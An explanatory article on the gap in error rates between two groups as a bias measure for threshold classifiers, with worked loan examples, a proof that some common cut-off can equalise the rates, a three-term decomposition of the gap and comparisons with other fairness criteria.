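# The gap in error rates between two groups as a measure of bias in a threshold classifier

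## What the error-rate gap is and how it is calculated

A threshold classifier sorts people or things into two classes by giving each one a score and comparing it with a cut-off. Banks use these classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and courts use them to flag defendants who seem likely to reoffend. A classifier may be wrong more often about one group of people than about another. The error-rate gap is the share of one group that the classifier gets wrong minus the share of the other group that it gets wrong. Researchers and auditors use it as one measure of bias among several.

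### Scores, cut-offs and true labels

Suppose a bank uses a model to give each person who applies for a loan a *score* from 0 to 100, where a higher score means that the person is more likely to repay. The bank picks a cut-off, *t*, approves everyone who scores *t* or more, and refuses everyone else. This is a *threshold rule*. Approval is a positive prediction (this person will repay), and refusal is a negative one.

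A prediction is right if it matches the applicant's *true label*, meaning whether the applicant would repay the loan. An approved applicant who repays is a *true positive*, and a refused applicant who would have defaulted is a *true negative*. The mistakes are the *false positive*, an approved applicant who defaults, and the *false negative*, a refused applicant who would have repaid. A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts all four outcomes. A group's *base rate*, *p*, is the share of its members who are truly positive, which here means those who would repay.

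True labels can be hard to obtain. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the bank's records cannot show which refusals were false negatives. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, describe the same problem in university data, which cannot show how rejected applicants would have done there. The example assumes that the bank once ran a trial in which it lent to every applicant, and so knows every label.

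### A worked example

The trial covered 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 repaid, and 100 from group B, of whom 80 repaid. The base rates are therefore 0.50 and 0.80. With a cut-off of 50, the two confusion matrices look like this:

| | Score 50 or more (approve) | Score below 50 (refuse) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
| Group A, defaults | 20 false positives | 30 true negatives | 50 |
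| Group B, repays | 72 true positives | 8 false negatives | 80 |
| Group B, defaults | 10 false positives | 10 true negatives | 20 |

The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier predicts positive. In group A that is 20 of 50 defaulters, or 0.40, and in group B it is 10 of 20, or 0.50. The *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier predicts negative. That is 10 of 50 in group A, or 0.20, and 8 of 80 in group B, or 0.10.

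The *group error rate*, *e*, puts both kinds of mistake together. It is the share of the whole group that the classifier gets wrong, and it is also an average of the two rates above, weighted by how many people each rate applies to:

e = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR

For group A this gives 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.30, which matches the 30 mistakes in the table. For group B it gives 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.18. The *error-rate gap* at cut-off *t* is then

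D(t) = e_A(t) − e_B(t)

so D(50) = 0.30 − 0.18 = +0.12. The bank's rule is wrong about group A more often by 12 percentage points.

The meanings of "positive" and "false-positive rate" vary between sources. In a loan model, "positive" usually means the good outcome, but Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, use it for failure on parole, since that is the outcome the assessment is meant to predict. Swapping the labels turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so it exchanges FPR and FNR but leaves *e* and D unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calculates the false-positive rate by dividing false positives by everyone predicted positive, which for group A would mean 20 of 60 approvals, or 0.33. Most of the technical literature calls that quantity the false discovery rate and keeps "false-positive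 rate" for the 0.40.

### The sign, the size and the ratio

D is positive when the classifier errs more often on group A and negative when it errs more often on group B. The order of subtraction is a convention, so anyone who reports a signed gap has to state it. The software toolkit AIF360 subtracts the error rate of the group the user marked as privileged from that of the unprivileged group, so a positive value means a higher error rate for the unprivileged group.

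Many authors drop the sign and report the absolute value, |D|. This is convenient when the question is only whether the groups differ, and with more than two groups there is no single difference to give a sign to. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn toolkit, describes a function that subtracts the lowest group's approval rate from the highest group's. But the absolute value doesn't show which group has the higher error rate. If a bank changes its rule and |D| falls from 0.12 to 0.07, the disadvantage may have shrunk, or it may have moved to the other group.

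The two error rates can also be compared by dividing them instead of subtracting. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of two groups with false-positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01. The difference is only one percentage point, but members of the first group are twice as likely to get a false alarm. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams of authors why their papers used differences, and all five said that earlier papers had done so. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference.

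Ranking classifiers by the ratio of error rates instead of the difference can reverse the order. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, recalculated published results for five face-recognition classifiers. On Asian faces, one missed 35.0% of women and 20.2% of men, while another missed 10.0% of women and 3.2% of men. By difference, the first is the most biased of the five (14.8 points) and the second the least (6.8 points). By ratio, the first is the least biased, at 1.73, and the second comes fourth, at 3.11. The rankings differ because the difference is closer to a count of the extra people harmed, and the ratio is closer to a comparison of one person's risk with another's. A practical advantage of the difference is that it is the same size whether one counts mistakes or correct answers. The ratio can change,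 since error rates of 0.02 and 0.01 have a ratio of two, but the matching accuracies, 0.98 and 0.99, have a ratio of almost exactly one.

### One cut-off, one population

The error-rate gap depends on the cut-off and the population as well as the model. Changing the cut-off or the population can change the gap, even if the model stays the same.

Start with the cut-off. Suppose the bank becomes stricter and approves only applicants who score 70 or more. Some defaulters whom it used to approve now fall below the line, which removes false positives, and so do some people who would have repaid, which adds false negatives. With plausible numbers for the same 200 applicants:

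| Cut-off | Group A: false negatives, false positives | e_A | Group B: false negatives, false positives | e_B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10, 20 | 0.30 | 8, 10 | 0.18 | +0.12 |
| 70 | 20, 5 | 0.25 | 28, 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 |

The model and the applicants are the same in both rows. Group A has many defaulters, so the stricter rule lowers its error rate. Group B consists mostly of people who would repay, and the stricter rule rejects 20 more of them and only 6 more defaulters, which raises the group's error rate. The gap changes sign, which suggests that some cut-off in between might bring it to zero. Formal definitions sometimes make the gap's dependence on the threshold explicit. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) defines equality of error rates as something a classifier satisfies "at a threshold τ".

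The gap can also change with the population, even if the cut-off stays at 50. For example, the bank might open a branch in a town where only half of group B's applicants would repay. If the rule is as good as before at recognising each kind of applicant, group B's FNR is still 0.10 and its FPR still 0.50. Its error rate becomes 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.30, the same as group A's, and the gap disappears. The rule has not improved for either group. Group B's error rate rose because more of its applicants at the new branch would not repay, and the rule misclassifies those applicants more often.

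The further apart FNR and FPR are, the more a shift in the base rate changes the error rate. If they are equal, the shift has no effect. Berk and colleagues' invented parole figures include an example. Their algorithm misclassifies 400 of 1,000 women. For the men, they double the number who fail on parole and change nothing else, and the algorithm misclassifies 600 of 1,500. FNR and FPR are both 0.40 in each group, so the error rate is also 0.40 in each, and the gap is zero even though the base rates differ. Berk and colleagues then retune the procedure for men so that a prediction of success is equally reliable for both sexes. Men's FNR drops to 0.20 and their error rate to 0.27 (400 of 1,500), which opens a gap of 13 percentage points to the disadvantage of women.

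Fazelpour and Danks point out that the same code for predicting which students will succeed may be unbiased at one university and biased at another. An audit in one setting therefore doesn't establish the gap in another. A buyer who wants to know the gap has to measure it on the people they will use the software to assess, at the cut-off they will use.

### Where the measure comes from

The measure goes by several names. Berk and colleagues use the term *overall accuracy equality* for the requirement that the gap be zero, since groups with equal error rates also have equal accuracy. They reported in 2017 that it was not commonly used because it treats true negatives and true positives as equally desirable, which is wrong in many settings. Defrance and De Bie (2023) make much the same criticism.

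D counts both kinds of mistake equally. In the loan example, group A's 30 mistakes at a cut-off of 50 consist of 20 bad loans, which cost the bank money, and 10 refusals of people who deserved a loan. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, suggest that a lender might care most about equal false-negative rates, so that deserving applicants from one group are not refused more often than those from the other. For decisions about jailing people before trial, they would look at false positives, since it may be worse to jail an innocent person than to release a guilty one.

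Zafar and colleagues call any difference between groups in misclassification rates *disparate mistreatment*. The first of the five versions they list uses the overall misclassification rate. In their example, three made-up classifiers decide which of six pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Only the third is free of disparate mistreatment, but it makes the most mistakes, misclassifying two of the three men and two of the three women. The gap can be zero at any level of error, so a report of the gap should include both groups' error rates.

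Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, define the *level of discrimination* as the absolute difference between two groups in a chosen cost function. This can be FPR, FNR or the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With the zero-one loss, the level of discrimination is |D|. The calculation alone does not justify the name, and they acknowledge that such differences may not be discriminatory in some domains, but assume for their purposes that they are.

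In 2026, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues described the difference and the ratio of error rates as "widely used" metrics. This conflicts less with the 2017 verdict than it seems to, because their "error rate" may be the overall rate or the rate within one class, and the face-recognition figures are false-negative rates.

### What "bias" means in this measure

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) rightly criticizes existing work for switching between statistical notions of bias and misclassification errors. Fazelpour and Danks define bias neutrally as systematic deviation from some norm, where the norm determines the kind of bias. For the error-rate gap, the norm is that a classifier should be wrong equally often about both groups.

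*Statistical bias* usually means a tendency to miss in one direction. At a cut-off of 50, the bank's rule approves 82 members of group B when 80 would repay, so it overshoots by only 2 points. Its 10 false positives and 8 false negatives nearly cancel in that figure, but the error rate adds them, for a total of 18. A classifier can therefore have almost no statistical bias in either group and still have a large gap in error rates between them. Chen and colleagues use "bias" in another technical sense, for one component of a model's error, and call the gap "discrimination".

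*Prejudice* is also different from an error-rate gap, although *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) observes that "bias" in discussions of AI usually brings to mind bigotry, such as racism or sexism. A gap can arise without prejudice if the information on the application form predicts repayment better in one group than in the other. Prejudice also does not always produce a gap. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) separates statistical bias in data, such as an unrepresentative sample, from *societal bias*, where the data are accurate but record an objectionable state of affairs. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a classifier could predict arrests equally well in both groups and have a gap of zero. For this reason, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects to definitions that compare an algorithm's output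 with the "truth" and leave out the social conditions behind it.

Technical papers can also use "bias" for a different number. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) uses "classifier bias" for a difference in acceptance rates. In the bank's figures, the acceptance rate is 60% for group A and 82% for the other group, a difference of 22 points, while the error-rate gap is 12 points. The difference in acceptance rates is unfavorable to group A, but it doesn't take into account who would have repaid.

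Proofs can establish when a single cut-off will close the gap, and statistics can show how much of a measured gap might be chance. Researchers use experiments on datasets to trace where gaps come from, and audits to measure how large they are in systems that courts and welfare offices use. Only studies that ask people can show whether they regard unequal error as unfair.

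## Why a common threshold can equalise two groups' error rates

In the loan example, the bank's rule was wrong more often about group A at a cut-off of 50 and more often about group B at 70. A similar reversal occurs whenever two groups have different base rates. If their scores are also spread out instead of bunched on a few values, at least one cut-off gives both groups the same error rate, whether the model is good or bad. A single cut-off for both groups is a *common threshold*, and one at which the gap is zero is an *equalising threshold*.

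### The proof

The argument follows from the definitions of FNR, FPR and the group error rate. It starts with two rules, approving everyone and refusing everyone.

With a cut-off below every score, the bank approves all applicants. It makes no false negatives, so FNR = 0, and every true negative becomes a false positive, so FPR = 1. The group error rate is then

e = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

With a cut-off above every score, the bank refuses all applicants. Now FNR = 1 and FPR = 0, so e = p. Subtracting group B's error rate from group A's in each case gives

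D(lowest cut-off) = (1 − p_A) − (1 − p_B) = p_B − p_A

D(highest cut-off) = p_A − p_B

These two values have the same size and opposite signs. In the loan example, the base rates are 0.50 and 0.80. If the bank approves everyone, it is wrong about 50 defaulters in group A and 20 in group B, so the gap is +0.30. If it refuses everyone, the gap is −0.30.

As the cut-off rises from the bottom to the top, D goes from one end value to the other. If D changes without jumps, it must equal zero at some cut-off in between, because a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another equals zero somewhere between them (the *intermediate value theorem*). When a score has no lowest or highest value, D only approaches its end values, but the argument still works because D has the same sign as each end value once the cut-off is low or high enough.

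D changes without jumps as the threshold moves if no single score belongs to a noticeable share of either group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) uses a slightly stronger condition, that the scores have a density, to prove that suitable thresholds exist for other fairness criteria. Gaps in the range of scores don't cause jumps, since D stays constant between 55 and 60, for example, if nobody scores in that range.

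The proof depends on measuring total error. The false-positive rate is 1 in both groups when the bank approves everyone and 0 in both when it refuses everyone, so the difference between the groups' rates is zero at both extremes and need not change sign in between. The same is true of the difference in false-negative rates. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with base rates of 50% and 30%, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate at every common threshold. These differences have opposite effects on total error, so the two groups' total errors can be equal even though their false-positive and false-negative rates differ.

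If the base rates differ, D is not zero at either end, so no score can keep the gap at zero for every cut-off. Some other criteria can be met at every cut-off. Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, point out that a model trained to be fair at one cut-off can lose that property when the cut-off moves. Their remedy is to match the groups' score distributions. If actual positives have the same score distribution in both groups, and so do actual negatives, then FPR and FNR are equal across groups at every cut-off. With different base rates, the error-rate gap would still vary with the cut-off.

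### Related existence results

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) fix the cut-off rather than the scores, and ask whether scores can be designed to give both groups the same FPR and the same FNR at that cut-off. They also require the scores to be calibrated within groups, meaning that in each group a fraction *s* of the people with score *s* are truly positive.

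Such scores exist provided that some classifier has the same FPR and the same FNR in both groups and makes reliable enough predictions in each. If the cut-off is 0.6, for example, at least 60% of its positive predictions and more than 40% of its negative predictions must be correct in each group. The condition is easier to meet when the available data predict the outcome better. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, and removed the differences in FPR and FNR while keeping the scores calibrated.

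The existence result for total error requires much less. It involves changing only the cut-off, and the scores need not be informative. It also guarantees less, since two groups can have equal total error even when one group's errors are mostly false positives and the other's are mostly false negatives.

*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) contains a proof that more closely resembles the one above. It concerns equal rates of positive predictions under a decision rule that cannot use group membership, and it also finds a balance point where a continuous function equals zero. That function never rises, so its zeros form a single interval. But D can rise, fall and rise again, so two groups may have several separate equalising thresholds.

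### When scores come in steps

Many scoring systems produce only a few different values. A tool that reports whole numbers from 1 to 10 allows eleven threshold rules, counting the one that predicts negative for everybody, and D can change sign from one rule to the next without equalling zero at either.

Suppose the bank's model gives only the scores 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The earlier results for cut-offs of 50 and 70 still hold, but any cut-off between them, such as 60, selects the same people as a cut-off of 70. The gap therefore jumps from +0.12 to −0.07 when the bank stops approving the 51 applicants who scored 50.

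The bank can repair this with a lottery. It approves everyone who scores 70 or more, refuses everyone who scores 30 or less, and approves each applicant with a score of 50 with probability *q*. On average, each group's error rate is then a mixture of its rates at the two cut-offs, and so is the gap:

D = q × 0.12 + (1 − q) × (−0.07)

The gap in expected error rates is zero when q = 7/19, or about 0.37. Group A's expected error rate is then 0.25 + (7/19) × 0.05 ≈ 0.268, and group B's is 0.32 − (7/19) × 0.14 ≈ 0.268. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes the same method, drawing the threshold at random from two values. Its construction follows 2016 work by Hardt and colleagues.

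The lottery uses the same probability for both groups, so the bank still has one rule for everyone. But the error rates are equal only on average, and a particular draw can leave a gap. The bank also has to tell some applicants that it refused them by chance while approving others with the same score. A model with finer scores would avoid the need for a lottery, if the data can support the extra detail.

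In a finite set of people, even fine scores change the error rates in small steps as the cut-off rises. If the 200 applicants in the trial all had different scores, the cut-off could pass one person at a time, changing one group's count of mistakes by exactly one. The difference between the two counts would start at +30 and end at −30, so it would have to be zero at some cut-off. If the groups differ in size, one mistake changes their error rates by different amounts, and the gap between the rates can skip over zero. For groups of 100 and 60, the largest step is 1/60, so some cut-off would bring the gap to within about 0.8 of a percentage point of zero.

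### Splitting the gap into three terms

The proof shows that D reaches zero but not what pushes it there. To see that, imagine that the rule handled group A's true positives and true negatives exactly as well as it handles group B's. Group A's error rate would then be p_A × FNR_B + (1 − p_A) × FPR_B. Subtracting this quantity from e_A, and adding it back before subtracting e_B, gives

D = p_A(FNR_A − FNR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(FNR_B − FPR_B)

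The *false-negative term*, p_A(FNR_A − FNR_B), is the part of the gap caused by the rule missing actual positives more often in one group than in the other. The *false-positive term*, (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B), is the part caused by the rule misclassifying actual negatives more often in one group than in the other. The *base-rate term*, (p_A − p_B)(FNR_B − FPR_B), arises because the groups contain different proportions of positives and negatives, and the rule misclassifies one more often than the other. It is zero if the base rates are equal or if group B's FNR and FPR are equal.

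For the bank's two cut-offs, the terms are:

| Cut-off | False-negative term | False-positive term | Base-rate term | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.050 | −0.050 | +0.120 | +0.12 |
| 70 | +0.025 | −0.050 | −0.045 | −0.07 |

At a cut-off of 50, the false-negative and false-positive terms cancel, so the base-rate term equals the whole gap. The rule misclassifies half of group B's defaulters but only a tenth of its members who would repay, and group A has more defaulters. At 70, the rule misclassifies a larger share of group B's members who would repay than of its defaulters, so the base-rate term changes sign.

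The existence proof also depends on the base-rate term. At the lowest and highest cut-offs, the two groups have the same FNR and the same FPR, so the other two terms vanish. The remaining base-rate term is p_B − p_A at the lowest cut-off and p_A − p_B at the highest.

An auditor should be careful about reading the terms as causes, because their sizes depend on how the split is made. The split could equally well use group B's base rate as the weight and group A's error rates in the last term. The total would be the same, but at a cut-off of 50 the base-rate term would fall from 0.12 to 0.06, and differences in FNR and FPR would account for the other 0.06.

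The two versions agree when FNR and FPR are each equal across the groups, a criterion called equalised odds, and only the base-rate term then remains. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) derive this case in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, where the size of the gap is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between FPR and FNR. They also show that, for any classifier, the gap is at most the base-rate difference times the sum of FPR and FNR, plus twice the larger of the between-group differences in FPR and FNR. They acknowledge that this limit need not be tight.

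Some papers misstate the relationship between equalised odds and equal overall accuracy. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) includes a proposition that equalised odds always produces equal overall accuracy, which is false in general if the base rates differ. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) makes the opposite mistake, remarking that the two are compatible only if the base rates are equal, although it also lists the exception, where the true-positive and false-positive rates add up to one. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, correctly derives the gap that remains and calls it a "base-rate floor", but describes the exception as a model that is no better than random. The exception requires only that the false-negative and false-positive rates be equal, which can be true of a very accurate classifier.

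### Equally informative scores, different base rates

Three examples show how differently an equalising threshold can turn out. In all of them the scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the true positives' scores have mean m and the true negatives' scores have mean −m, then

FNR(t) = Φ(t − m) and FPR(t) = Φ(−m − t)

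A larger m means that the two kinds of people are further apart and easier to tell apart. The results for the three examples are:

| Base rates (A, B) | m (A, B) | Cut-off | e_A | e_B | D, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.0 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.31 | 17.0% | 12.5% | +4.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | −15.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 3 | 48.9% | 49.7% | −0.8 |
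| 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | −15.0 |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | 1.51 | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.0 |

In the example where m is 1 in both groups and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, the groups have the same FNR and the same FPR at every cut-off, so only the base-rate term is left and D(t) = 0.3 × (FNR − FPR). FNR rises with the cut-off and FPR falls, so they are equal at only one cut-off. By symmetry, this is t = 0, where FNR, FPR and both groups' error rates all equal Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159. Zhao and colleagues' upper limit at this cut-off is 0.095, although the gap is zero.

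A bank that wanted the fewest mistakes would choose a slightly higher cut-off. Mistakes are fewest where a small rise in the cut-off would add as many false negatives as it removes false positives. If the groups are the same size, 35% of all applicants are truly positive, so for these distributions e^(2t) = 0.65/0.35, which gives t = 0.31. At this cut-off, FNR is 0.245 and FPR is 0.095 in both groups, but the error rate is 17.0% in group A and 12.5% in group B. This result is a counterexample to the proposition in *Machine learning fairness notions*.

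The equalising threshold is a reasonable rule in this example. It raises the overall error rate from 14.8% to 15.9%, and group A does slightly better than at a threshold of 0.31.

But that depends on how the model expresses its scores. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of being truly positive in group A but only 20% in group B, so the scores are not calibrated within groups. The most accurate cut-off is 0 for group A alone and 0.69 for group B alone. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) includes a proof that when scores are calibrated within groups, the best cut-off is the same for both groups and depends only on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If the costs are equal, the best cut-off is a probability of 0.5.

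Suppose the bank uses group membership to convert every score into a calibrated probability of repayment. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rates are 15.9% for group A and 11.2% for group B. The proof still applies to the converted scores, so an equalising threshold still exists, but it is now about 0.045. The bank would have to approve anyone with at least a 4.5% chance of repaying, and it would misclassify about 35% of each group. The conversion preserved the ranking of applicants within each group and changed only how applicants in one group rank against those in the other.

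### Less informative scores for one group, equal base rates

If both base rates are 0.5 but group B's scores are less informative, with m = 0.5 compared with m = 1 for group A, the rule at t = 0 misclassifies 15.9% of group A and 30.9% of group B.

No finite cut-off closes this gap. Group A's actual positives score higher on average than group B's, so a smaller share of them falls below any given cut-off. Group A's actual negatives score lower, so a smaller share of them falls above it. The false-negative and false-positive terms are therefore both negative at every cut-off. The base rates are equal, so the base-rate term is zero and cannot offset them.

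The gap shrinks as the cut-off becomes extreme. At t = 3 it is only 0.8 points, but the rule then rejects nearly everyone and misclassifies almost half of each group.

When two groups have equal base rates, a threshold that equalises their error rates isn't guaranteed, but one may still exist. At the new branch in the loan example, half of each group would repay, and the gap was zero at a cut-off of 50. At that cut-off, the rule rejected good payers more often in group A and approved defaulters more often in group B, and these two differences cancelled out.

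### Less informative scores and different base rates

If group B's base rate drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the existence result applies again. The error rates are equal at about t = 1.51, where the rule misclassifies 35% of each group. At t = 0 it misclassifies 16% of group A and 31% of group B, so closing the gap raises both groups' error rates.

At t = 0, the false-negative and false-positive terms together put group B 15 points behind. The base rates differ by only 0.1, so the base-rate term can never offset more than 10 points. The cut-off therefore has to rise until the rule performs so badly for both groups that group B's disadvantage is small enough to offset. At t = 1.51, the base-rate term of +0.082 cancels the false-negative term of −0.074 and the false-positive term of −0.008.

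Applied to loans, this rule refuses 70% of the people in group A who would repay and 84% of those in group B. Refusing every applicant would misclassify 40% of group B, so at this threshold the model lowers that group's error rate by only about 5 percentage points. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues base their measure of bias on the principle that equal error rates mean no bias. By that standard the rule at 1.51 is unbiased, though it is hard to see why anyone in either group would prefer it.

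A smaller difference in base rates makes the equalising threshold more extreme. If group B's base rate is 0.45, the threshold is about 2.03 and both groups have an error rate of 42.5%. As the difference approaches zero, the threshold increases without limit, and at zero no equalising threshold exists. If group B's base rate is above group A's, the threshold moves in the other direction. When group B's base rate is 0.6, the threshold is −1.51, and the rule approves 70% of the defaulters in group A and 84% of those in group B.

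*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that a common threshold will typically produce different error rates because groups differ in how risk is distributed among their members, and that the gap in error rates reveals more about these distributions than about the quality of the decisions. The error rates can still be equal at particular thresholds, but these are exceptions, and where they fall also depends on the distributions.

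### Several thresholds, and scores that carry no information

The three examples have at most one equalising threshold each, but this is not a general rule. Let group A have a base rate of 0.5 and mean scores of 1 for true positives and −1 for true negatives, as before. Let group B have a base rate of 0.6, and shift all its scores up by one, so that its means are 2 and 0. The gap then closes at three cut-offs:

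| Equalising threshold | Error rate in both groups |
|---|---|
| −1.71 | 38.3% |
| 0.36 | 17.4% |
| 2.86 | 48.4% |

The shift produces the middle threshold. Group A's error rate is lowest near 0 and group B's is lowest near 1, so between those points A's rises while B's falls, and the two cross. The base rates produce the outer two thresholds, because they determine which group has the higher error rate when the bank approves or refuses nearly everyone. All three thresholds satisfy the definition, so a search that stops at the first one with a zero gap could return one with more than twice the errors of another.

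An equalising threshold can exist even for a useless score. Suppose the model gives each applicant a random number. If the bank sets the threshold at the median of those numbers, it approves half of the good payers and half of the defaulters in each group. FNR and FPR are then both 0.5, so the error rate is 50% in both groups, whatever their base rates.

Berk and colleagues discuss a similar procedure, which ignores all information about offenders and randomly predicts failure for each one with probability 0.30. In one version, 80% of the men and 29% of the women actually fail. The procedure has the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate for both sexes, but its total error rate is 62% for men and 42% for women. Tossing a fair coin instead would close this gap by lowering the men's total error rate and raising the women's, both to 50%.

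## How the gap compares with other fairness criteria

The random procedure that predicts failure for 30% of offenders has an error-rate gap of 20 percentage points, but it predicts failure equally often for men and women. Whether it passes an audit depends on whether the auditor requires equal error rates or equal rates of predicted failure.

A *fairness criterion* is a requirement that some such quantity be the same in both groups. For the bank's 200 applicants at a cut-off of 50, the best-known criteria give these figures:

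| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | What one needs to know | Bank's rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy equality | Group error rate | Predictions and everyone's true label | 30%, 18% |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted positive | Predictions only | 60%, 82% |
| Equal opportunity | FNR | Predictions for everyone who is truly positive | 20%, 10% |
| Equalised odds | FNR and FPR | Predictions and everyone's true label | FNR 20%, 10%; FPR 40%, 50% |
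| Predictive parity | Share of positive predictions that are correct | True labels of those predicted positive | 67%, 88% |
| Calibration within groups | At each score *s*, a fraction *s* of the group is truly positive | Scores and everyone's true label | Depends on the scores |
| Treatment equality | False negatives per false positive | Predictions and everyone's true label | 0.5, 0.8 |

All of these criteria require knowing who belongs to which group, but only demographic parity needs no true labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Predictive parity needs labels only for people who received a positive prediction, so a bank can check it from ordinary loan records. To measure the error-rate gap, the bank also has to know whether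 the refused applicants would have repaid.

### The concern behind each criterion

Demographic parity is meant to ensure equal access to benefits such as loans or jobs by requiring that each group receive them at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require similar rates, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. In the loan example, demographic parity would mean approving the same share of both groups even though 50% of one and 80% of the other would repay.

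Equal opportunity requires that people who merit the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in either group. In lending, for example, people who would repay should be equally likely to get a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) defend requirements of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, pointing out that non-offenders who get higher risk scores than non-offenders in another group have done nothing to earn them.

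Predictive parity and calibration matter most to people who have to act on a prediction. Suppose a score of 0.7 means an 80% chance of repayment in one group and a 60% chance in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a lender who knows this has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Calibration removes this incentive by making each score mean the same chance of repayment in both groups.

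Treatment equality compares the ratio of wrongful refusals to bad loans in each group. The bank wrongly refuses one member of group A for every two bad loans it makes to that group, and four members of group B for every five bad loans. A difference in this ratio may mean that the bank accepts more wrongful refusals in one group to avoid each bad loan.

Requiring equal total error comes closest to requiring that the system work as well for one group as for the other. This is reasonable for a speech recogniser, where one mistake is about as annoying as another. It fits less well where false positives and false negatives do different harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets using a single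 threshold.

### How total error hides the direction of mistakes

At the bank's new branch, the error-rate gap is zero, but good payers in group A are twice as likely to be refused as those in group B.

A gap that isn't zero can also point the wrong way. The simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has 20,000 invented people in two groups of equal size, with base rates of 50% and 30%. A hidden signal separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. The score combines this signal with the group's base rate to give a calibrated probability. The results below include total error and the share predicted positive, which follow from the published rates:

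| | Group A, cut-off 0.50 | Group B, cut-off 0.50 | Group B, cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| FNR | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Total error | 27.4% | 22.3% | 26.8% |
| Share predicted positive | 49% | 21% | 41% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 73.1% | 68.5% | 53.9% |

At the common cut-off of 0.50, the two groups' false-positive rates differ by 17 points and their false-negative rates by 24, but their total error rates differ by only 5. The first two differences have opposite signs and mostly cancel.

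Group A has the higher total error rate, but which group is worse off depends on what a positive prediction leads to. If it leads to a loan, group B is worse off, because the rule turns away more than half of its deserving applicants and little more than a quarter of group A's. If it leads to detention, group A has the stronger complaint, because its harmless members are almost three times as likely to be detained as group B's. The gap is +5 points in both cases because it doesn't depend on which outcome people want.

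The simulation also gives group B its own cut-off of 0.30, which brings its FPR and FNR almost level with group A's. Each group's cut-off then equals its base rate, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for A. A score equal to the base rate means that the person's signal neither raises nor lowers their probability. People in both groups therefore need the same strength of evidence to reach their cut-off, and because the signal is equally informative in both groups, the error rates are nearly equal.

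The change moves the classifier further from predictive parity. Only 54% of group B's positive predictions are now correct, compared with 73% of group A's. Overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%.

### Equalised odds and the gap

The separate cut-offs also shrink the error-rate gap, from 5.2 points to 0.6. Equalised odds does not guarantee this. When FNR and FPR are each the same in both groups, the false-negative and false-positive terms of the gap vanish and only the base-rate term is left:

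D = (p_A − p_B)(FNR − FPR)

If two groups have the same false negative rate (FNR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) but different base rates, the gap in their error rates is zero only if FNR = FPR. In the simulation, both rates are close to 27% in both groups, so the gap is nearly zero.

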